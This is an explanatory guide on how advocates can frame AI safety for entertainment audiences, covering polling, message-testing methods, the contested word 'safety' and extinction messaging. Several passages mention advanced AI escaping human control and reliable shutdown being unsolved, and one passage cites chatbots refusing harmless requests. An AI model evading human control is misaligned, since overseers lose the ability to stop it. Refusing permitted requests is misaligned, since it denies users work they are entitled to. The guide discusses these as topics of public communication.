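# How to frame AI safety for general entertainment audiences

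## Framing, entertainment audiences and how an effect is measured

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most tasks, including systems that nobody has built yet. People in the field have mostly written for one another and for governments. Some now want to reach a wider public through online video, films and television, where viewers did not come to learn about AI and can stop watching at any moment. These advocates have to decide what to call the problem and which part of it to present first.

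Communication researchers use "framing" to mean choosing which aspect of an issue to put first, and in what words, without changing the underlying facts. Dietram Scheufele, who has studied framing for almost three decades, defines it as how communicators present information, as opposed to what information they present (European Science-Media Hub, *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication*, 2026). In the clearest cases, two wordings of the same fact are logically equivalent. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation gives the same information as one who says that 10% die. Advocates who talk about AI rarely have equivalent wordings to choose between. They mostly choose a theme, the subject a message leads with, such as jobs, children or extinction.

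### One claim, three messages

Take one claim about advanced AI: several companies are trying to build systems that match people at most tasks, and researchers have no reliable way yet to keep such systems under human control. A scriptwriter could turn it into any of these:

- A safety message: "Researchers have no reliable way yet to keep advanced AI under human control. Several companies are trying to build it anyway, and they want it to match people at most tasks."
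- A jobs message: "Several companies are trying to build AI that can do most of what you do for a living. Researchers have no reliable way yet to keep it under human control."
- A family message: "Several companies are trying to build AI that can match your children at most of what they are learning to do. Researchers have no reliable way yet to keep it under human control."

Listeners who stay to the end hear both halves of the claim in every version, but those who leave after the first sentence hear only about control in the safety version, and only about work or children in the other two. So when an audience leaves early, the choice of theme also determines which facts people hear, and the textbook distinction between how something is said and what is said becomes less clear.

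Writers can also easily slip from framing into adding claims. Suppose the scriptwriter tries to improve the family message by adding "before your daughter finishes school". That is a forecast, which the other two versions don't contain. If the family message then does best in a test, nobody can tell whether parents responded to the mention of their children or to the date.

### Who is watching

An entertainment audience consists of people who come across a message while they watch, listen or scroll for enjoyment. An engineer who came to a conference to hear about AI will sit through a definition, and so will an official who needs a briefing to make a decision. Someone scrolling between two comedy clips has no reason to, and can swipe away.

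Entertainment audiences already know something about AI, though. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. A quarter of adults use them for fun or entertainment, compared with 13% who use them to get news. Many viewers therefore know AI as a product on their phone, and a warning about it has to make sense to people whose own experience of it may be pleasant.

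Entertainment audiences also know the films. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was job loss, including his own, and described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. He then brought up "Terminator", in which, as he recalled it, robots "came back and killed everybody". He is only one person, but he already connected AI with both job loss and extinction before any advocate spoke to him, and he ranked job loss first. Specialists have usually seen the same film, but they have much more material to weigh against it.

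### Attention, understanding, concern, salience, action

A framing can change at least five things:

1. Attention, or whether people stop and keep watching. Video platforms record it as watch time, which comes up again with online video.
2. Understanding, or whether people could restate the claim afterwards.
3. Concern, or how worried people say they are when someone asks them about the issue.
4. Salience, or how high people rank the issue among all the problems they care about.
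5. Action, such as voting on the issue, writing to a representative, giving money or passing the message on.

Advocates often take success at one of these as a sign of success at the next. There are specific reasons why it isn't.

People can watch a whole video and still misunderstand its claim, because the part that keeps them watching may not be the part that makes the argument. For example, an opening shot of marching robots may hold viewers' attention well but leave them believing that the danger comes from robots' physical bodies, when the claim was about software that people cannot control.

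Understanding does not reliably produce concern either. The "deficit model" assumes that public scepticism comes from a lack of knowledge and that more information can fix it. Scheufele considers this model thoroughly discredited after decades of research on motivated reasoning, people's tendency to judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. A viewer may fully understand the argument about control and still conclude that engineers will solve the problem. Many people also worry about AI without being able to explain any argument for worrying.

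Greater concern about AI may not make the issue more salient, because it competes with other issues. A person can be very worried about ten things at once but can rank only one of them first. AI can fall in the ranking even as worry about it rises, if worry about something else rises faster.

To act, people need something to do and some belief that it will help. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch said of AI. Voters have some grounds to agree with him. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a summary of a September poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, reports that 39% of US adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% trust the Republicans more. Scheufele also thinks the real difficulty is acting on knowledge, and he criticises official COVID messages for dwelling on loss,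 which he calls the opposite of what social science recommends. Warnings about AI are nearly always about loss, and his criticism probably applies most to advocates who want people to do something. A message about what people stand to lose might worry them without making them any more able to act.

The order is rough, and people sometimes skip a step. Data centres are the obvious example. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres near them, and 8% like such leaders. Even among supporters of Republican congressional candidates, the friendlier group, 44% dislike them and 14% like them. Some of those voters will attend a planning meeting without ever having considered AI one of the country's big problems.

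### Concern and salience in 2026

Most Americans are already uneasy about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 people, reports that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Another 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited. Among people over 30, most of the rise in concern came in the first two years. Among adults under 30 it has continued, and this year a majority (55%) were more concerned than excited for the first time. The AP-NORC poll that Labow summarises, of 2,140 adults in late September, found that 64% think AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% think it is developing too slowly.

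Only 9% are on the excited side, so a campaign to raise concern would mostly target the 37% with mixed feelings or try to make worried people more worried.

People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In the same June survey, Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults expect AI to shrink the number of American jobs within 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers polled by Gallup worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Pew asked adults about AI, while Gallup asked workers about technology in general, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is too large to be explained by wording alone.

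Salience is another story, and how low it looks depends on how pollsters ask.

When people are given a list of issues, they rate AI in the middle. Pew Research Center asked registered voters about 16 issues before the November midterm elections, and 44% called AI very important to their vote. That put it eleventh, one point behind gun policy and three ahead of environment and climate policy. The economy came first with 84%. Voters rated each issue separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on October 4, shows a similar order among economic worries. Half of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, roughly the same share as for people being unable to find work (48%) and far fewer than for petrol and energy prices (74%) or food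 and consumer goods prices (73%). The National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* covers a separate AP-NORC poll, in which about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress and about eight in ten wanted the same for lowering living costs.

People rarely mention AI when a poll doesn't give them a list of problems to choose from. Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and people may give more than one answer. In July, 28% of 1,200 adults named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, and 11% each the economy in general and the cost of living. Gallup's table has no separate category for AI, and the nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", drew less than 0.5%. That category's highest share in 2026 was 1%, in April. Some people who had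 AI in mind may have answered "jobs", but that category was also at 1%. The July poll is older than the autumn ones, and AI may have gained a little since, but it would have to gain a great deal to reach the top ten.

Over half the public is worried about AI, but under half of voters call the issue very important when a pollster names it, and almost nobody brings it up unprompted. If that is right, the issue lacks salience, and a study that measures only concern measures the outcome advocates least need to improve.

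None of these questions is directly about advanced AI. Pew Research Center asks about AI "in daily life" or in the economy. The closest question is from AP-NORC, on whether the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults call this extremely or very important, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. People can call every item on such a list important, and it is hard to know whether they picture a superhuman system or a badly behaved chatbot.

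### Four ways to measure an effect

A message test is any study in which researchers show people alternative messages and compare the responses. Researchers commonly use four methods, each suited to a different question.

The randomised survey experiment is the only one of the four that can establish on its own that a message caused a change. Researchers randomly assign people to see one of several messages or none, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, and the effect of a message is the average answer in its group minus the average answer in the group that saw none. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021, *Science Communication*) reports an experiment of this kind within a nationally representative online survey. It varied both text and pictures and measured opinion on developing, funding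 and banning AI. Researchers need to vary text and pictures separately to tell which of them changed people's opinions.

The outcomes also show the limits of the design. Support for a ban is an opinion people give when asked, which differs from salience because a person who backs a ban in a survey may never think about AI again. The experiment also predates ChatGPT's release in 2022, and its participants had far less first-hand experience of AI than today's viewers, so the size of any effect could well be different now.

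Sample size trips up many such tests. Suppose 500 people see each message and about half of each group say they are very worried. The margin of error on the difference between two groups, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.062,

or about six points either way. If the jobs message beats no message by seven points and the family message beats it by five, the researcher can say that the jobs message worked and cannot quite say so of the family message. It would be a mistake to conclude that jobs beat family. The difference between them is two points, with the same six-point margin. Shrinking that margin to two points takes roughly 4,800 people per message. Studies with answers on a scale, say from one to seven, often report the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. An effect of 0.2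 on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 is a shift of 0.3 points out of seven.

A further problem, which more participants won't fix, is that people in an experiment have agreed to watch, often for payment, while entertainment audiences can stop at any time. If a ten-minute video raises concern by six points among people who see all of it, but only one viewer in ten on a video site finishes it and the rest are unaffected, the average rise among everyone who pressed play is 0.6 points. A milder video that raises concern by two points and keeps half its viewers to the end would average 1.0 points. An experiment in which everyone watched to the end would wrongly favor the first video. Researchers can avoid this by letting participants skip or leave, and counting everyone they assigned to a video, including those who left.

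Before-and-after questions are cheaper. The researcher asks people how worried they are, shows them something, and asks again. This can prove that answers changed but not that the message changed them, because other things happen in between and the first round of questions may itself set people thinking. For example, Pew Research Center found that 43% of adults were very concerned about petrol and energy prices in January 2026, 60% in July and 74% in early October. The United States' military conflict with Iran began during that period. A producer who released a documentary on energy prices in February and surveyed its viewers in January and October might have credited the film with a 31-point rise in concern.

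A comparison group helps to isolate the effect of watching. If concern rises from 50% to 60% among viewers and from 48% to 55% among people who did not watch, the estimated effect is ten points minus seven, or three. That estimate is still unreliable if viewers chose to watch, since people who pick a documentary about AI may already have been growing more worried. The same caution applies to Brewer et al. (2022), who found that use of technology news predicted change in people's support for AI, while science-fiction viewing was related to change only under certain conditions. The news may have changed people's views, but people whose views were already changing may also have sought out the news. When researchers assign messages at random, asking people's views beforehand is valuable because comparing each person with their own earlier answer removes much of the noise.

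MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, is a way of ranking many messages quickly. The researcher shows each participant a small set, perhaps four messages, and asks which is the most compelling and which the least, then repeats this with other sets. The Seismic Foundation used it to compare messages about AI, in a study that belongs with the material on jobs and children. Each message's score is

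(times people chose it as best − times people chose it as worst) ÷ times shown,

which runs from −1 to +1. A message that appears 400 times, with 180 choices as best and 60 as worst, scores (180 − 60) / 400 = 0.30.

The method's strength is that it forces participants to choose, even if they would call all twelve messages "very convincing". The scoring has two weaknesses. First, every set produces exactly one best and one worst, so if all messages appear equally often, the scores add up to zero whatever the messages' quality. Twelve weak messages will still produce a winner with a clearly positive score, and scores from studies that tested different messages can't be compared. Second, a message chosen 150 times as best and 150 times as worst scores zero, as does a message that nobody chose for either. The first divides the audience and the second bores it, a difference that matters a great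 deal to a video creator. Researchers can avoid this second problem by publishing the best and worst counts alongside the scores.

MaxDiff records which message people judge compelling, but not whether it made them more worried. People may not be good judges of what would change their own minds.

The dial test comes from television and political advertising. Researchers show a video to a focus group and give each person a dial, often marked from 0 to 100, to turn up or down as they watch. The result is a line showing the group's ratings over the whole running time. An editor can see, for example, that ratings fell at three minutes ten, when the presenter began explaining how companies train models. No other method here gives that kind of detail. People rating how "interesting" a video is will produce a different line from people rating how "convincing" it is, and some write-ups leave out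 which instruction they were given. The individual ratings also matter, because an average of 50 may come from a room of indifferent people or from one in which half are at 90 and half at 10. Groups are usually small, a few dozen people at most, and their members cannot swipe away, so a dip in the line is only a guess at where a real viewer would leave. A high line at the end doesn't show that anyone's concern will last until the next morning. The dial test is therefore useful for fixing a script but poor for deciding whether the finished video works.

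## What the word "safety" conveys to a general audience

A scriptwriter with a safety message still has to decide whether to use the word "safety". AI safety researchers use it as shorthand for preventing catastrophe, above all the loss of human control over advanced AI. Most other people know the word from car adverts, medicine packets and social media rules, and have no reason to think the researchers mean something different.

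### One sentence, four readings

Suppose a presenter says, "The company weakened its safety rules before the launch." Viewers will follow the sentence, but they will picture different events depending on what "safety" means to them.

| Reading of "safety" | What the viewer thinks the company did |
|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | Released a model without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or act outside human control |
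| Product safety, as with cars or medicines | Cut back the tests that catch faults, such as wrong medical advice |
| Content moderation, which social media companies call "trust and safety" | Let the chatbot write jokes and political opinions that it used to refuse |
| Security | Made the model easier to steal, or easier for hackers to misuse |

Interpreting "safety" as content moderation causes the most trouble, because some viewers would welcome the change. They might like the company more as a result, without the presenter ever knowing.

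UK focus groups give the clearest evidence of what people take "safety" to mean. For Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), researchers spoke to 35 people about "AI assurance", the British government's term for checking whether an AI system deserves trust. None had heard of the term. They considered "bias audit" jargon, but all understood "safety testing", which one man explained as "seat belts, air bags". The moderators had paired the safety terms with the example of driverless cars, which must partly explain his answer. But participants also compared AI checks in general with car testing, so people probably think of product safety even without that example.

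This both helps and hurts advocates. The government wanted terms that would reassure people, and participants found "safety testing" very reassuring. A word that makes people think of airbags may also make them think that somebody competent has already dealt with the problem. But some participants still would not ride in a tested driverless car until plenty of other people had, and they did not trust developers to test their own products.

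Americans gave different answers when a question steered them towards the public good. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". Participants submitted their own answers and ranked other people's. They wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. They also worried about misuse and about relying on technology that people don't understand. These concerns are closer to the field's than seat belts are, but loss of control was not among the main findings.

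Professionals don't agree on the boundaries of "safety" either. YouGov sorted interviews with the British public into 14 themes, one of which was "Safety and catastrophic risk", with separate themes for online harms, privacy and human oversight. By contrast, the questionnaire for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has questions on "AI safety testing" that cover flaws, hacking, harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes.

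Entertainment audiences rarely wait for a definition, so a phrase that needs none is very useful. A presenter could still define "safety", since definitions do have some effect. In FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), people answered nine questions about their understanding of AI differently after reading a short definition of AI. That was a before-and-after comparison, so the definition may not have caused all of the change.

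### How the word became contested

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) recounts that for most of a decade the phrase "AI safety" was used mainly by a small group worried about catastrophe, while people who worked on biased algorithms or surveillance saw themselves as belonging to separate fields. After chatbots reached the public, the phrase came to cover nearly everything that could go wrong with them. By March 2024, the new US AI Safety Institute had a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

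Some of the term's original users objected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction, wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on existential risk, preferred to name the specific worry: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." A person who attended a White House advisory committee's discussion feared, correctly, that conservatives would come to equate AI safety with "woke AI".

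In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". *The AI Security era has begun*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, interpreted this mostly as an attempt to please the new Trump administration, but also as a return to catastrophic risks. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reports that Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change, which gives some support to the second interpretation. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, added that it still took seriously the problem of controlling highly capable systems. He presumably said so because the word "security" had not made it obvious.

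The US government followed within months, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argue that the change marked a move from reducing long-term risk to speed and global competition. Lutnick explained it by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He thus associated censorship with "national security", the phrase others were adopting as a safe replacement for "safety".

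The dispute grew much louder in September 2026. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about superintelligence, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. President Trump called the fears an "AI Hoax" and compared them to global warming, which he considers a scam. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026), Trump wrote that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs is a strong and smart president. The split doesn't follow party lines neatly. Steve Bannon, a Trump loyalist, and Bernie Sanders, a progressive senator, both think developing AI without a plan is too dangerous.

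Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (21 September 2026) makes the censorship charge at length. It argues, roughly, that social media companies and governments once relied on supposedly neutral experts to decide what people could post, and that some of those experts have moved into AI. In its account, safety organisations now publish alarming incidents, journalists on philanthropic grants report them, and the resulting fear helps the same organisations become official overseers. It adds that since chatbots increasingly answer people's questions, whoever defines "safe" AI will influence what people can find out.

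The article's best evidence is the career of Aviv Ovadya, who suggested ways to limit Trump's posts in a 2021 submission to Facebook's Oversight Board and in 2023 joined a committee for an OpenAI programme on public input into AI rules. His career links the two fields, but it is weak evidence about people who test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The article criticises METR, one of the main organisations that test AI models, on different grounds, citing its chief executive's politics and its work with RAND, a research organisation with large federal funding. Most readers won't examine the argument that closely, and the comparison is easy to remember because "trust and safety" and "AI safety" share a word.

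The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* makes the same charge from the user's perspective. It invites readers to ask a chatbot for material that questions climate policy or election integrity and see the "safety" guardrails stop them. This version may be more persuasive to an entertainment audience, because about half of American adults use chatbots and some of them will have had a harmless request refused. If the company called the refusal a safety measure, they have already learned a meaning of "AI safety" that has nothing to do with losing control of advanced AI.

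Transformer's 2025 prediction that people would hear much less about "AI safety" has not come true. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) uses the phrase for the whole debate, including the side that wants AI companies to go faster. A viewer who hears that someone "works in AI safety" may reasonably wonder which side that person is on.

### The name of a movement and the name of a demand

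"AI safety" is also the name of a movement with its own organisations, donors and opinions, while "safety testing" and "safety standards" refer to things companies would have to do. A viewer can want the tests and distrust the movement, and the September attack was largely aimed at the people who would do the testing. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, points out that a field's boundaries affect which researchers the public regards as experts. A television producer who books "an AI safety expert" could get someone who studies either loss of control or hate speech.

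There is strong evidence of public demand for AI safety measures. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which 1,007 likely US voters chose between opposing policies, each presented with the arguments against it. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. A focus on safety review beat a focus on AI's opportunities 69% to 19%. A formal review like the one for new drugs, which reflects the product reading of "safety", beat a lighter approach 68% to 20%. Mandatory safety testing before release had the support of 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans.

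The institute campaigns for public attention to advanced AI and recruited voters from opt-in online panels, so it would be unwise to lean on it alone. Others have found much the same:

- In a Fox News poll, most registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and nearly eight in ten called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, as Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.
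- A Quinnipiac University poll ended on 27 September, when the "hoax" posts were already circulating. In it, 71% said they would be more likely to back a candidate who wanted stricter AI safety safeguards, according to the Taiwanese report NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」*.
- The University of Maryland gave people arguments for and against making companies disclose to the government, on request, how they trained AI that makes decisions. A majority found the argument about government overreach convincing, and 74% favoured the rule anyway.
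- Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. It also found that 97% wanted rules on AI safety and security, but a statement that almost everyone accepts tells an advocate very little.

None of these polls measures how people react to the word "safety" alone. For example, the AI Policy Institute's standards option named biological weapons and AI that evades human control, so voters were judging the policy it described.

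There is much less evidence on the name of the movement, and it doesn't show hostility. The research organisation Rethink Priorities had about 1,200 British adults rate several causes on a seven-point scale, each shown with its name and a short description. "AI safety" averaged 6.00, "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95, "effective giving" 5.65 and "longtermism", the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, 4.75. Many more people wanted to learn about AI safety than about longtermism. In a separate study, Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they liked a movement that put resources into various causes, including making advanced AI safe. Democrats tended to like every cause more than Republicans did.

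The results suggest that a demand for safety testing would appeal more to a politically mixed audience than a movement would, since Republicans supported testing as much as Democrats did but viewed movements less favorably. The comparison is loose because the surveys asked different questions in different years. Rethink Priorities also did its work before the events of September 2026, so any claim that "AI safety" is now a toxic label is a guess.

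### Tests of labels

Safe to Say's *The other side tests its messaging. You should too*, a website with advice for AI advocates, recommends avoiding "AI safety" because the term is becoming partisan. It also claims that replacing "ban" with "standards" raises support by 9 to 20 points, citing a study of 60,000 people that it does not name. It tests its own advice on simulated audiences. A ban and a standard are different policies, so the difference in support may have nothing to do with wording.

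Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the label, in which one group hears "AI safety" and another hears "AI security" or "AI control" in an otherwise identical message. The closest study is a 2019 survey experiment with 2,000 American participants by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Researchers asked people which technologies use AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, and showed each person only one of the four terms. The answers depended on the term for nine of the ten technologies, which ranged from Google Search to industrial robots. People who saw "automation" selected about one more technology on average than people who saw "AI".

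The researchers also varied whether a statement said that AI, robots, or both need careful management, and the choice of term made no detectable difference to agreement. Most Americans in the survey (82%) agreed, which left little room for a word to raise agreement. So a label can change what people picture without changing whether they want it managed carefully. An advocate who wants viewers to think about advanced AI should also consider what the label makes them picture.

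Rethink Priorities tested the names of movements more directly. It split about 2,100 American adults into three groups that saw only the names, only the descriptions, or both. Most names did worse alone than their descriptions did, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, probably not knowing what the name meant. "Longtermism" did badly in all three groups. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did well despite being an ugly phrase, most likely because newcomers can work out what it means.

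The researchers then set up prediction markets on six of their results, and the markets got four wrong. In one of those four, traders gave a 72% chance that the British public would like "effective giving" more than "AI safety". Choosing a label by instinct is therefore risky, even for people who follow these subjects.

Climate campaigners have learned a similar lesson from a much larger study, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation (2026), of more than 83,000 adults in six countries. "Net zero" was the least popular climate term tested, although support for climate solutions was strong. The term is precise to specialists but unclear to nearly everyone else. "AI alignment", the field's term for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has the same problem. "Safety" has a different problem, because people think they already understand it.

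To test what different labels convey at little cost, researchers could record one thirty-second clip in several versions that differ only in the label, let people skip it, and ask those who watched to write down what the speaker was worried about. They could then count how many described a catastrophe, a faulty product, censorship or hacking. This would measure understanding, which polls on AI regulation rarely do.

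### The substitutes

"Control" comes closest to what the field means by "safety". In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, so the institute's questions that made voters choose between two policies are a better guide. On those, 62% to 78% supported oversight. "Human control" is clearer than "control" alone, which doesn't specify who controls whom, and critics already describe AI safety as "thought control". "Off switch" is more vivid, but it makes the remedy sound easy, when researchers regard reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem.

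"Guardrails" has become the word politicians use, and Trump has mocked it. It is also vague, so a viewer who hears it learns only that somebody wants to limit something. The AI Policy Institute counted safety requirements, transparency rules and worker retraining as guardrails in its question about local data centres, while the Dossier uses the word for a chatbot's refusals.

"Standards" is politically safer and polls very well. But it refers to a solution, which isn't useful to viewers who haven't yet heard of a problem. It probably belongs at the end of a video, once people want to know what can be done.

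"Security" appeals to Republicans less than its advocates suppose. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government national-security testing of the most capable models, while mandatory safety testing had 72% support in both parties. The proposals also differ in that only the first specifies government testing, but the results give no sign that "safety" puts conservatives off. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support security measures against hackers or foreign rivals, such as export controls (72% to 61%). "Security" therefore suits a story about criminals or China, but fits badly with one about a system that nobody attacked and nobody can control.

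"Danger" is the plainest of the substitutes, and unlike "safety", it isn't used as a department name at social media companies. Nobody seems to have tested it against "safety". The word conveys that people should worry but not what they should worry about, so a viewer who fears for their job will assume that the danger is unemployment. "Pro-human" doesn't name the threat either, and the Future of Life Institute has built its "Protect What's Human" campaign around a similar idea.

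"Superintelligence" used to be the most exact term. Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass people in all intellectual activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the one-word term. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* explains that the order applies the term to technology that already exists. Under the government's usage, "nobody should build superintelligence until we can control it" would also forbid the chatbots that viewers already have on their phones.

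Some in the industry like the new name. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said that nobody wants an artificial sweetener, and Elon Musk promised to rename his AI company, according to Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026). Few other people have adopted the name. TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* reports that American searches for "super intelligence" roughly tripled at one point after the order. But "artificial intelligence" was still the more common search in all fifty states by late November, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*. IBTimes UK cites an analysis that found only about one in twelve online posts about AI by Republican politicians used the new term.

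The change may already have confused some survey respondents. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and its form now says "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. In the survey that ended on 1 November, 13.9% of firms answered that they did not know, up from 9.6% in the previous survey, while the share that said yes hardly changed. The rise may have another cause, because it is unclear exactly when the new wording began.

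Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the new name, "super intelligence", will backfire on the White House. In HotNews.ro's *De ce vrea de fapt Trump să se spună „super inteligență"*, a Romanian version of an AFP report, he argues that if "artificial" frightens people, "super" sounds even more worrying. The GovAI survey similarly found that support for developing "high-level machine intelligence" was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale than support for developing AI. Advocates can convey the same concern without the confusion over the new name by saying "AI smarter than humans", which no executive order has redefined. In a CNN poll in September, 88% of Americans said the prospect of such AI worried them.

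## Extinction and loss of control as the message

Most Americans already say that AI smarter than humans worries them, so an advocate could simply tell them that, at worst, it might escape human control and kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this message in its plainest form in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had already presented it to a mass readership in a 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called for shutting down the large computer clusters that train the most powerful systems, with no exception for governments or militaries.

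The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a milder version in May 2023. The one-sentence statement called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The book makes a much stronger claim than the statement. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign the statement in good conscience. Morris (2026), in *VET*, suggests that some signatories meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, while headlines implied that extinction might be near. The book's title gives no probability or date, and the only sensible response is for nobody to build the thing.

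Advocates can also lead with loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. Loss of control could lead to extinction, and it also covers futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything. Viewers need less explanation to understand "extinction", but they have to accept more claims to believe it could happen.

### Why MIRI speaks bluntly

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. In 2024 MIRI, as people call it, published a communications strategy with a very definite aim: to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most capable AI systems worldwide. It gave three reasons for blunt language:

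1. Other organisations already offer a watered-down message, although many of their staff privately agree with MIRI, so hardly anyone is making the candid case.
2. Audiences are numb to political speech and know when someone is manipulating them.
3. The measures MIRI wants are so drastic that only the full argument will move anyone to adopt them.

MIRI thinks the third reason is probably the most important. Legislators build coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI fears that this bargaining will reduce any AI law to "ineffective compromises". A legislator who sees AI as a threat to jobs can reasonably accept a law that saves some of them. MIRI sees no equivalent half-measure against a system that would kill everyone, so it wants legislators to understand that their own children would die.

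By the same reasoning, softer messages lead viewers to demand the wrong remedies. A viewer who fears losing their job may want retraining, and one who has heard about chatbots harming teenagers may want age limits. Neither measure would stop a company from building superintelligence.

The argument depends on MIRI's view that nothing short of a shutdown will work. If mandatory testing or slower AI development would also reduce the risk, a softer message that leads to those measures would help. Many people who share MIRI's fear disagree with it about the remedy, so they have much less reason to insist on the bluntest wording.

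MIRI also has reasons that don't depend on persuasion. In a companion update, MIRI described honesty as a good default and a way to bring its main ideas into the range of opinions people consider respectable. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's attitude, so someone who sounds ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone invites others to treat the belief as shameful. This is good advice for a presenter, although it rests on his experience of conversations, not on a test.

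MIRI mainly tries to reach policymakers, and it wants to reach the public partly because elected politicians try to please voters. Its writers are uneasy about some of the techniques that hold an entertainment audience. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* explains that the team fears readers will take engaging prose for a sales pitch and look for hidden motives, and concludes that MIRI is "barely in the persuasion business at all". People who make online videos are in that business, so they will probably have to present MIRI's claim in a different style.

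Polls from September 2026 give a rough idea of what people want when extinction warnings are all over the news. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies' calls for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it, which is well short of what MIRI is asking for.

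### The psychological case against

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case against leading with extinction. They accept that AI could cause extinction, but argue that most people can't take the message in because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers that have no link to their own lives. Existential risk also came last of six themes in their MaxDiff test.

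They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of any of the three effects in messages about AI. They are extrapolating from research on other subjects, so each premise needs its own test.

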